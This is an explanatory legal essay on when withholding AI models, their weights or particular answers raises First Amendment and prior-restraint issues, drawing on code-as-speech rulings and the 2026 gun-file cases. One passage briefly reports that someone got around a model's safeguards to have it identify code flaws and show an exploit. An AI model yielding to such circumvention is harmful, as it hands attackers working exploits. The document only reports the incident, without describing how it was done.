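# When Withholding AI Models Raises Free Speech and Prior Restraint Problems

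## What counts as withholding a model, and what is a prior restraint?

Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, and lately governments, sometimes keep a model from the public because they judge it too dangerous, usually for fear of misuse. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as easily as a defender, and one with extensive biological knowledge might help a novice make a weapon. But people also use models to write, learn and do research, and scientists publish models and the methods behind them much as they publish other findings. In the United States, limiting any of these activities can conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Whether it does depends a good deal on which part of the model is withheld and who decided to withhold it.

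### What there is to withhold

A current AI model starts as program code and a very large body of data. Training turns the two into *weights*, the numbers the model has learned. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, together make up the entire working model. Anyone who has both, and enough computing power, can run a copy.

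The leading American labs have mostly not released their weights. Instead, they run the models on their own servers and sell access. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) contrasts this practice with the growing use of models that people download and run themselves. *Hosted access* means using a model on its provider's servers, either through a chat application or by connecting one's own program. The customer gets the model's answers but never sees its weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the public can download, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1.

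*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. People often loosely call any downloadable model "open source". Meta, for example, publishes Llama's weights and the code for running it, but does not release the training code.

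A provider that hosts a model can later cut off one user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or shut the model down. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall them. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy that someone else has stored.

"Withholding a model" covers at least five acts. A lab can withhold the research papers that explain its methods. It can publish the papers but withhold the source code, the human-readable text from which machine-readable object code is compiled. It can let customers use the model but withhold the weights, or withhold access to the running model too. Or it can open the model to everyone but block particular kinds of answer, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen.

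Blocking a model's answers works much better while its weights stay private. Users of open-weight models can trivially disable outside safeguards such as content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. A government that wants to suppress one narrow class of answers therefore has a reason to want the weights withheld too, even though the same weights produce everything else the model can say.

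### Who decides

A lab may come to withhold something in three ways. The government can order it to, through a statute, a license requirement, an injunction or an agency's directive. Officials can pressure the lab without ordering anything, leaving the lab to formally make the choice. Or the lab can decide on its own. Pairing each of these three ways with each of the five things a lab might withhold gives fifteen combinations.

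| What someone withholds | Government order | Government pressure | The lab's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | A judge blocks a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, 1979 (not AI) | The Trump administration asks labs to pause research on breaking encryption, 2026 | Google DeepMind makes it harder for its scientists to publish, 2025 |
| Source code | Arms-export rules require a license for Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, 1990s (not AI) | *Hypothetical:* an agency asks a developer to take a code repository offline | Meta publishes Llama's weights without its training code |
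| Weights | A Biden-era export rule covers model weights; the Trump administration rescinds it in May 2025 | *Hypothetical:* an official asks a lab to put off an open-weight release | OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2, 2019 |
| Access to a running model | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The White House asks OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Google keeps Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, September 2026 |
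| Particular kinds of answer | *Hypothetical:* a statute forbids models to answer questions about making nerve agents | Fable 5 returns with a new safety filter that a Commerce Department lab has tested, July 2026 | Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons |

The column of orders includes two older entries because much of the legal argument about AI borrows from them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers who favor restricting dangerous models, describes both. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. In the other case, Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program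 both as a paper and as source code, and argued that the license requirement kept him from teaching it or presenting it at conferences.

There is much less history with AI models themselves. The June 12, 2026 order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not then separate its users by citizenship, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government relented at the end of the month.

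Pressure is harder to document than an order because it may leave no public record. The clearest example so far is GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source as saying that two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The article called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI confirmed the main point in a statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that customers would need clearance from the US government before they could use the model. Although this was formally a request, its effect on a customer the government declined to clear would have been nearly the same as that of an order.

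The encryption episode concerns an earlier stage of research, before there was a paper to suppress. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help defeat encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did, and in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A request to stop working is broader in one way than a request to stop publishing, and the public learned of this request only months later.

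Labs were withholding models and research well before the government took an interest. In February 2019, OpenAI kept back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake news. According to The Decoder, some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave safety as its reason for keeping Gemini 4 Argon from the general public. But labs may have other motives. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for Google DeepMind scientists who want to publish, and the reason seems to have been competition more than danger.

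Some events could fit in two columns. Fable 5's new filter is in the column for pressure because Anthropic agreed to it, but Anthropic did so while a formal order was keeping the model offline. The law firm Steptoe lists the filter among the terms of the model's return, along with a promise to coordinate future launches with the government. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which column a refusal belongs in. Mark and Scher offer DeepSeek's R1 as an example of true censorship because it refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. They may well be right, but the refusal alone does not establish whether Chinese officials demanded it, hinted at it, or never had to say anything.

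### Prior restraint

A *prior restraint* is a government order or license requirement that stops expression before it happens. For example, if a newspaper must show its proofs to the mayor before printing, the mayor can keep the public from reading a story. If a builder instead wins damages over a false story the newspaper has already printed, the law punishes the speech only after the public could read it. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* lists three common forms: a law that prohibits publishing certain information, an injunction that forbids a person to speak on some topic, and a requirement that officials approve a communication before it goes out.

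American distrust of prior restraint goes back to England, where until 1695 printers needed a license and could publish nothing without the approval of church or state. CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a page from a US government commission, quotes the Supreme Court's rule that there is a "heavy presumption" against any system of prior restraint. The best-known application is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Court let newspapers keep publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the standard that, to justify a restraint, publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. They observe that merely asserting national security does not meet this standard.

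Timing matters so much, even when a later fine could be ruinous, partly because it changes who decides. To punish a speaker, the government has to bring a case, prove it, and often persuade a jury. A censor can refuse permission alone, and the refusal stands unless somebody sues. The censor also acts on a forecast of harm, before an audience can say that the fear was silly. An official who allows something dangerous will be blamed, while one who suppresses something harmless will probably never hear about it. The decision is also often secret, so the public doesn't know that anything was suppressed.

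That last concern has concrete examples in AI. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a stated export, and outsiders could read it only because the press obtained it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. It is not clear which models these were or whether the labs received orders or requests. A lawyer would want to know whether they were orders before calling this a prior restraint.

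There is a real argument for requiring approval before release, even though courts like that form of control least. Punishment afterwards deters people, but it cannot retrieve published weights. If a set of weights were catastrophic, a government that waited for the release would act too late. The argument is much weaker for hosted access, where the provider can withdraw the model when trouble appears, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it.

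The term "prior restraint" has no single agreed definition, and lawyers for speakers try to apply it to almost any law they are attacking. Some prior restraints are lawful. For example, cities require permits for parades, and courts have separate tests for when such requirements are acceptable.

### How a court sorts a restriction

*Coverage* means that the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. A driver with a speeding ticket has no free-speech defense, because driving fast is not speech. *Protection* means that the Amendment also bars the particular restriction on covered speech. The Amendment covers a protest march, but a city may still keep the march off a highway at rush hour. People who say that "code is speech" have usually argued for coverage and assumed that protection follows, which it does not.

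How much the government has to prove to defend a speech restriction depends mainly on whether the restriction is based on the message. A *content-based* rule restricts speech because of its message, as when a town forbids lawn signs about the school budget but allows signs about garage sales. Most content-based rules face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Few rules meet that standard. A *content-neutral* rule, such as a ban on loudspeakers after ten at night, applies regardless of the message. It faces *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important government interest and does not allow the rule to burden speech substantially more than that interest requires. The loudspeaker ban would probably stand, since it protects residents' sleep and still allows loudspeakers during the day.

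None of this applies without *state action*, meaning conduct attributable to government. A mayor who orders a novel off a bookshop's shelves may violate the novelist's First Amendment rights, but a bookshop that refuses to stock it does not. First Amendment Watch describes the minimum guarantee as freedom from censorship by the government, or by a private party who acts through a judge's injunction, so a company that persuades a court to gag its critic is also using state power. When a lab decides by itself what its model will answer or who may use it, that is *private content governance*, the rules and decisions by which companies determine what people may say, see or do on their services. Such decisions can narrow what people can say or learn, but a user cannot challenge them under the First Amendment. State action is hardest to establish for the cases in the table's middle column, because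 both an official and a company acted.

### A model conveys ideas and also does things

Free-speech law treats a locksmith's manual as speech, so a ban on printing it would have to pass the tests above. It treats skeleton keys as tools, so a state that forbids people to carry them is restricting conduct, even though someone could learn about locks by studying a key. An AI model can serve either function. It can explain how a kind of software flaw arises and then, when connected to the right tools, break into a server.

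Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, which has both expressive features and purely functional ones, such as elevator shafts. They argue that the plans for the functional parts do not gain First Amendment protection merely because architects and engineers communicate through them. They concede that a skyscraper does not talk. A model's function is largely to produce language, and the same text may go to a human reader or trigger an action such as a web search.

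Their discussion of biological weapons shows the problem. They argue that preventing a model from giving weapon instructions resembles a ban on conduct more than a ban on speech. But they later accept that such instructions would still be speech, that a filter for them would probably be content-based, and that the government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny. These positions are in tension, though the tension is hard to avoid entirely because the government's purpose is to prevent an attack but the filter can examine only words.

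The complaint that led to the order against Fable 5 also involved answers that could help both programmers and attackers. According to Steptoe, someone got around the model's safeguards and had it identify security flaws in a piece of code and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. A programmer needs the first kind of answer to repair the code and may need the second to be sure that the repair works, but an attacker could use both.

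## When is computer code protected speech?

Judges were dealing with text that also performs tasks long before chatbots. Programmers write code in languages and read one another's programs to learn from them, but a running program can also encrypt a message, copy a film or help make a gun. The Supreme Court has never settled when the First Amendment covers code, so most of the law comes from the federal courts of appeals, called circuits. Each circuit's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its own region, and the circuits have openly disagreed since February 2026.

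### Encryption programs

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that he asked the State Department for permission to share it, as the export rules required. The department refused for both the source code and the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and the district court agreed with him on every point. It even treated object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, as a protected language, because the compiled program still contained the text of the original.

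In 1999, the Ninth Circuit also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It considered how cryptographers used source code to state algorithms, test hypotheses, and review each other's work, and compared this to the way economists use graphs. The government had argued that it was regulating what the program could do, not the ideas in it. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people as well as for computers. It took no position on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used object code to express anything.

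The panel was divided, and the separate opinions anticipate most of the later debate. Krause (2026) reviews them in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the gun-file ruling discussed below. Judge Bright joined the majority but wrote that source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect that function. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption source code was a building tool. In Nelson's view, a professor might share it to show colleagues the machine he had built, but the machine's purpose was still to encrypt messages.

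*Bernstein* has no legal force today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the 1999 opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never happened. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled and let Bernstein post both the paper and the code. Other courts have continued to cite the opinion's reasoning. Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn (2003), has explained that she was defending the principle that protection for speech should not depend on the speaker's language or medium. That seems right, and it explains why an algorithm written in the programming language C should get no less protection than one written in English. But the principle doesn't help much in deciding how the law should treat the C version's ability to encrypt data.

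Peter Junger, a law professor, faced the same export rules when he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected code more broadly than the Ninth Circuit had. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because it gives programmers "an expressive means" of exchanging information and ideas about their work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. As Krause points out, the court did not ask whether anyone actually used the code this way, because it was enough that they could.

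The Sixth Circuit accepted that code also performs functions, but it left this for the later step of deciding whether the government had justified its rule. It chose intermediate scrutiny for that step and sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. Its holding on coverage still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

### Code for machines, customers and programmers

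In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, which includes New York, considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The court held that the First Amendment did not cover the program because it was meant to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". It made no difference that a person placed the trades, since the sellers expected customers to obey the program mechanically.

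*Vartuli* is still good law in the Second Circuit, but it is narrower than it may look. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the gun-file ruling, notes that the *Vartuli* court expressly distinguished software distributed to convey information or opinions. The outcome depended on how people sold and used the program, so the same code might have been speech in a finance seminar where people studied it to see how its author thought about currency markets.

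A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit made this idea more systematic. Eric Corley had posted a program online, in both source and object code, that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to traffic in such tools, and Corley raised the First Amendment as a defense. The court asked whom or what a programmer is communicating with:

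- A programmer who uses code to instruct a computer is never engaged in protected speech, even if "communication" is a fair word for it.
- Code directed at a program's user may or may not be speech. It depends on whether the program gives the user something to think about. If the user merely sets the program going, that brief human action does not turn the program's function into expression.
- Code directed at another programmer is speech. This includes object code as well as source code, because a skilled reader can learn from either.

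Corley's code came within the third group, so the First Amendment covered it, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that the law applied to the program only because it could make a computer decrypt a disc, and that this capability was not speech. The decision remains binding in the Second Circuit. It is probably the clearest illustration of the difference between coverage and protection, because the court held that the code was speech but still let the law keep it off Corley's website.

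### The 2026 ruling on gun files

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number, which anyone with the files and a 3D printer can make. The company had already fought the federal government over applying arms-export rules to such files. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing them for use by state residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain digital instructions to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a gun manufacturer's license. The law covers design files and similar code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to produce a gun or a gun part.

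The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, some of whose members wanted the files, sued together. The parties then spent years fighting over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In 2023 a New Jersey judge dismissed the free-speech claims because the plaintiffs had not included enough in their complaint about what the files expressed. The judge explained what was missing and offered them a chance to add it. They declined and appealed, arguing that the First Amendment protects all computer code.

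A three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against them on February 12, 2026. The decision was unanimous, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology. Krause, writing for the court, agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that coverage "cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional". A person who invokes the Amendment must show that the law burdens a particular use of the code that involves communicating ideas. The Amendment does not cover code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

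To decide whether a piece of code is covered, the court told judges to look at five things:

1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use it in context, including exactly how a writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through the code, and with whom or what. A programmer may be addressing another person or only a machine.
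4. The purpose of the code, which might be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
5. What the code communicates, if anything.

The opinion does not rank these factors or say how many a speaker needs. The court did not apply them to any file because the complaint gave it too little information. First, the court could not tell which files the New Jersey law affected. The complaint listed many formats and referred to files "concerning" the Liberator or a rifle magazine, but a file concerning the Liberator might be a history of the gun, which the law does not forbid anyone to distribute. Second, the complaint did not explain what the restricted files expressed. It asserted that they were important technical, scientific, artistic and political expression, and that every file had these values "in the abstract". At this stage of a lawsuit, judges accept the plaintiff's factual allegations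 as true but disregard bare conclusions, and the court treated these statements as bare conclusions.

The plaintiffs' second argument for covering everything was that the files were information, and the Supreme Court had called the creation and dissemination of information speech. Krause answered that the Court had said this only in passing, in a case about the sale of pharmacy records, and compared the gun files to navigational charts. Courts have treated an aeronautical chart as a product that pilots rely on, much like a compass, rather than as a book of ideas. The comparison helps up to a point, but the chart cases were lawsuits over faulty charts, and making a publisher pay for a plane crash is very different from making it a crime to publish the chart.

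Because the court decided only the question of coverage, it did not address prior restraint, whether the New Jersey law is content-based, which level of scrutiny would apply, or whether the state could justify the law. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* overstates this decision about one thin complaint by presenting it as a general victory for laws like New Jersey's. (Everytown's support fund had filed a brief on the state's side.) By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code. This is true only in that the Third Circuit had never before said that code could be covered. A company in that region that could once have cited *Junger* to argue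 that all source code is speech now has to prove that its own code is covered.

### Kerr's padlock and the reply to it

Much of the Third Circuit's reasoning comes from the law professor Orin Kerr, whose *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000) criticized *Junger* soon after the decision. Kerr imagines someone who has designed a new padlock and wants to explain how it works. The designer could write a description, but the other person would learn more by taking the lock apart. By the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the padlock is an expressive means for exchanging ideas about padlocks. Robbing a bank would likewise be speech, because it is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. If an act or object counts as speech whenever it conveys information about itself, then everything counts as speech, and courts can no longer distinguish speech from conduct under the First Amendment.

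Rozenshtein quotes this passage at length and agrees with it, and Krause uses the bank robbery to explain why a mere capacity to communicate is not enough. The argument is a very strong criticism of the court's stated reason in *Junger*, but a weaker criticism of the result. Programmers choose names, add comments and arrange source code so that a colleague can follow it, whereas nobody designs a padlock mainly for other people to read. Junger himself wanted to post his programs to teach, and he could probably have met a stricter test than the Sixth Circuit's, as Bernstein had.

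Krause also disputes the comparison with a musical score, arguing that music is expressive whenever someone plays or composes it, whereas some code is purely functional, and that a score cannot carry out a practical task merely by being written down. The first point is convincing. The second is less so, because source code cannot carry out a task either until someone compiles and runs it. The real difference seems to be that a musician's performance is itself expression, whereas the encrypted file or gun part that code helps produce usually is not.

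In its August 2026 petition, Defense Distributed does not deny that code does things, but replies that the disagreement is about order: "where does functionality enter the First Amendment analysis?" The Sixth Circuit considers function after finding that the First Amendment covers the code, when the government defends its rule. The Third Circuit treats function as a reason to demand more evidence from the speaker before the First Amendment applies. Defense Distributed argues that the Supreme Court follows the Sixth Circuit's order in other areas of speech law. Incitement leads to crimes and threats cause fear, but the Court still treats both as speech and asks when the government may punish them.

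These examples are less alike than the petition suggests. A threat does harm because somebody understands it, but a printer can make a part from a file that nobody understands. This was roughly the distinction in *Vartuli*, and Defense Distributed itself says that the relevant line is whether something communicates to human beings.

Still, I expect the order to matter a great deal in practice because it determines who has to prove what. In the Third Circuit, whoever claims coverage must supply facts about the code's readers, uses and purposes at the start of the case. Defense Distributed complains that this can amount to demanding an expert technical account before either side has gathered evidence. If the speaker fails, the state never has to justify its law, whereas the Sixth Circuit's approach requires it to do so. *Corley* suggests that a government can meet that burden when the code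 is dangerous mainly because of what it does.

The petition says the other appeals courts support its position. It cites *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit observed that every circuit to have considered the question treated writing and communicating code as protected speech. But the government had conceded First Amendment coverage in *Green*, so the court did not have to decide it. *Corley* is also less helpful to the company than the petition suggests. It held that the First Amendment covers code that conveys information, but also that some uses of code are never speech, which is why Krause relies on it.

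The petition's question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without anything more. By calling the code "communicative," Defense Distributed assumes much of what the Third Circuit found missing. The company insists that its complaint was not bare, since it said that the files do not run by themselves and that printing requires further software and human judgment. But according to the passages that Krause quotes, the complaint also said that one class of files was "ready for insertion into" a 3D printer. The petition says only that some files in that class can be prepared for manufacturing equipment. Even if the Supreme Court adopted the Sixth Circuit's rule from *Junger*, the company might not win, because *Junger* was about source code and, as Krause notes, design files may not fit the division between source and object code at all.

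### A Florida court adopts the factors

A second dispute over gun files shows how speakers may adapt to the ruling. In early February 2026, California sued CTRLPew, a Florida company whose website links to guides and design files for homemade guns. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported that the company responded within days by suing California's attorney general, arguing that he was chilling its speech. The company filed the new case, *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, in a federal court in Florida, which is not bound by Third Circuit rulings. But according to Defense Distributed, on February 27 the Florida judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive", adopted the five factors, and denied temporary relief because the company had not alleged enough facts to apply them.

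CTRLPEW then rewrote its complaint. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on May 1, reads almost like a set of answers to the five factors. It says that the files are three-dimensional models with no machine commands, and that to print one, a user must create a new file with separate software. Most users, it says, open the models on a screen, turn them around, compare them and look for hidden jokes. Its main example is the "Joshie Woshie 9", a model of a pistol frame covered in hearts and slogans mocking Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, with a portrait of him in the style of a Japanese cartoonist. The words "Cereal Number 1" make fun of Shapiro's views on serial numbers.

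These are allegations, and California may dispute them. They weaken the complaint that the Third Circuit's test requires too much at the start, since CTRLPew supplied the details in about two months. But they also show where the test will be difficult to apply. The cartoon of the governor is obviously political speech, and a law that banned it as a picture would probably be struck down. Yet the cartoon is on a pistol frame, and if decoration were enough, anyone could get First Amendment coverage for a gun file by drawing on it.

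The same complaint also describes practical uses of the files. One plaintiff, Jonathan Adams, owns a homemade gun whose grip has broken off three times, and he wants to fix it with a reinforced design that CTRLPew's co-plaintiff has made but not published. A judge applying the five factors would consider both the joke and the repair, but the factors include no rule for a single file that offers both. The Third Circuit's instruction to look at the particular use that a law burdens might help. A state could argue that it is concerned only with printing, and the company could answer that the state has forbidden it to send the file to people who just want to look. A court following *Corley* would probably treat the file as covered by the First Amendment and then ask whether the restriction was justified, which seems a more natural stage at which to deal with the conflict.

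### The petition in the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the gun-file case in April 2026, and Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10 (Supreme Court docket No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). New Jersey waived its right to respond, but on September 24, about two weeks before the justices were due to discuss the petition, the Court asked the state for a response. The state filed its brief in opposition on November 25, and as of early December the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

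The request for a response is a mildly good sign for the company, because at least one justice did not want to reject the petition without one. Most petitions that get this far still fail. The Court could also take the case without addressing code. The first question in the petition is whether the New Jersey court should have returned the lawsuit to Texas, after an appeals court there told the Texas trial judge to request it. If the justices decided only that question and the company won, a Texas court might consider the gun files afresh under different precedents.

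### What is wrong with "code is speech"

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, describes his case as a landmark that established code as speech. Rozenshtein writes that the slogan "code is speech" became part of how Silicon Valley sees itself, and that it goes well beyond what the Ninth Circuit said. He reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that something can be speech even though it is code. That does not settle whether a given piece of code is speech, or whether the government is regulating what the code expresses or what it does.

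The results of the cases support him. Only in *Bernstein* did an appeals court rule against a restriction on code, and it withdrew that opinion. The Sixth Circuit held that Junger's programs were covered but did not decide whether he could post them. Corley's program was also covered, but he still had to take it down. The sellers in *Vartuli* and the publishers of the gun files did not win even a ruling that their code was covered. A developer who treats the slogan as a right to publish any program is relying on a right that none of these courts has used to strike down a law in an opinion still in force.

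Except for the Sixth Circuit, the courts have paid close attention to what people were doing with a program, though the slogan also suggests that the program alone is enough to classify it. Bernstein's colleagues read Snuffle to check his mathematics. The Ninth Circuit's reasons would hardly have applied to a bank that bought a compiled copy to protect its transfers and where no one had ever looked at the code.

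Code can be both a tool and speech. Krause excludes purely functional code but leaves room for a program that does a job and also communicates an idea. Under that standard, a cryptographer with Bernstein's evidence would very likely still be covered, even in New Jersey, although he would have to produce the evidence. Rozenshtein's test is stricter than the Third Circuit's and would cover code only where its expressive function outweighs its practical one.

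## Are model weights speech?

No American court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The closest AI rulings from 2026 addressed other questions. In March, a court treated a California law requiring developers to disclose facts about their training data as a regulation of commercial speech and found it likely constitutional (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In August, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Defense Department, but that case concerned retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. In October, Vagle wrote that it was still unclear whether weights are speech and proposed building safeguards into any licensing law either way.

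Lawyers argue by analogy to court cases about computer code, but the analogy fits weights badly. Nobody writes weights line by line, as a programmer writes source code. Training produces them, usually by starting from random numbers and adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The result is a file of numbers, billions of them in a typical language model, that does nothing by itself. A separate program has to load the numbers and combine them with the user's input, a process called *inference*.

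### Rozenshtein's argument against coverage

The best-known argument that weights are not speech is the one Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made in April 2024. It rests on a claim about use and a claim about form. People use source code to express ideas to each other, he argues, whereas they use weights to make a machine perform inference. Weights would also be a hopeless medium for anyone who did want to communicate through them. To show this, he prints the Python source code for a toy model next to a list of its weights. Anyone with a little Python can follow the code, but he says that even a skilled engineer could not find any meaning in the numbers. (The numbers he prints seem to be random, so there was nothing in them to find, but he says trained weights would be no easier.)

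Rozenshtein accepts that speech and non-speech lie on a spectrum with no clear dividing line. He puts weights "comfortably on the non-speech side" and research papers and human-readable source code on the speech side. He generally supports open-weight models, and argues only that courts should not presume that distributing weights is speech.

Near the start, Rozenshtein writes that weights function "solely" as machine-readable instructions, but later he writes "primarily". A single researcher who learned something from a set of weights would refute the first claim but not the second. He also praises courts for never repeating the trial judge's holding in *Bernstein* that object code is protected expression, but this overlooks *Corley*. If a skilled reader's ability to learn from object code was enough there, the fact that weights are numbers cannot be decisive.

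One of the two exceptions Rozenshtein allows concerns users. The government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's object code is not protected, because people have a right to play it. A limit on sharing weights might similarly violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model. But he thinks this exception will rarely matter, since most people use models such as ChatGPT and Claude on the provider's servers.

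The other exception is for a release that is itself a political statement. If a programmer posted a model's weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, much as it did when a man burned his draft card to oppose the Vietnam War. But the government won that case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), and Rozenshtein expects it to win here too if its interest is important and unrelated to suppressing the message, and if the law limits speech no more than necessary. This exception gives developers very little protection because the protester could still condemn AI regulation in every other way, and a government worried about cyberattacks would have the same reason to stop the release if the programmer had no opinion about regulation.

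Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, an April conference presentation, reach the same conclusion as Rozenshtein. They argue that weights are predominantly functional parameters, that people do not use them to communicate, and that sharing them is therefore conduct. They would still protect people's right to receive a model's answers, which they distinguish from the components that produce the answers. They add that security researchers describe weights as valuable assets that someone might steal or misuse. That is a good reason to guard weights, but it does little to show whether they are speech, since an unpublished novel can also be stolen and is still speech. Mark and Scher also think that the First Amendment probably does not cover weights.

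This position depends entirely on the factual claim that people don't communicate through model weights. Trevino and Nikolich say their question applies to all AI models but is most urgent for frontier ones. The answer may differ between frontier models and other models, because a company's customers and a scientist's colleagues use the weights very differently.

### The case for covering weights

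Rozenshtein was responding to a letter that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, sent to the Commerce Department in March 2024 with Mozilla, 21 other organizations and a number of academics. The letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), is mostly about competition, research and safety. Its constitutional claim takes up part of one sentence and a footnote. The signers warn that broad export controls on weights "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", and that courts may find the government has not justified them. They cite *Bernstein* and *Junger* but don't explain how rulings about source code would extend to weights.

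CDT did explain this two days later in its own, much longer comment. CDT (2024) concedes that weights are not code. It compares them to a very complex database that only a machine can read, and admits that this could matter, because the earlier courts cared that at least some people could read source code. But it calls weights "arguably more expressive" than encryption software, because Bernstein's program could only scramble messages, while a language model's weights reflect the characteristics of an enormous body of human writing and can be run to produce stories, explanations and ideas.

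This difference between a language model and Snuffle is real, but it mainly concerns their output. A printing press produces only expression, yet the press itself is still a machine. The First Amendment can still limit how the government regulates such tools. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. A restriction on weights could likewise violate the First Amendment because of its effect on people who use them to write and learn, even if the weights are not speech.

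CDT also overstates the strength of the precedents. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit sent the question of whether the export rules met the First Amendment's requirements back to the trial court. CDT says the court ruled against the government and found that the rules had not met those requirements.

**Weights as scientific data.** Another argument relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court also said that creating and disseminating information is speech, and that there was "a strong argument" for treating the prescription records as speech. No author put a message into those records, and hardly anyone would read them line by line. If they are still speech, a table of numbers that captures patterns in human language might be too. Rozenshtein himself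 accepts that weights are in some sense a highly compressed version of the training data.

Krause, in the gun-file ruling, reads *Sorrell* much more narrowly. She points out that the Court assumed, without deciding, that the records were a "mere commodity". Vermont still lost because it had targeted marketing messages that conflicted with the state's goals. On this reading, *Sorrell* does not make weights speech, but it would still help a developer against some laws. If Congress let companies publish weights only for models that never generate criticism of the government, the law would face a serious First Amendment challenge even if weights were a mere commodity.

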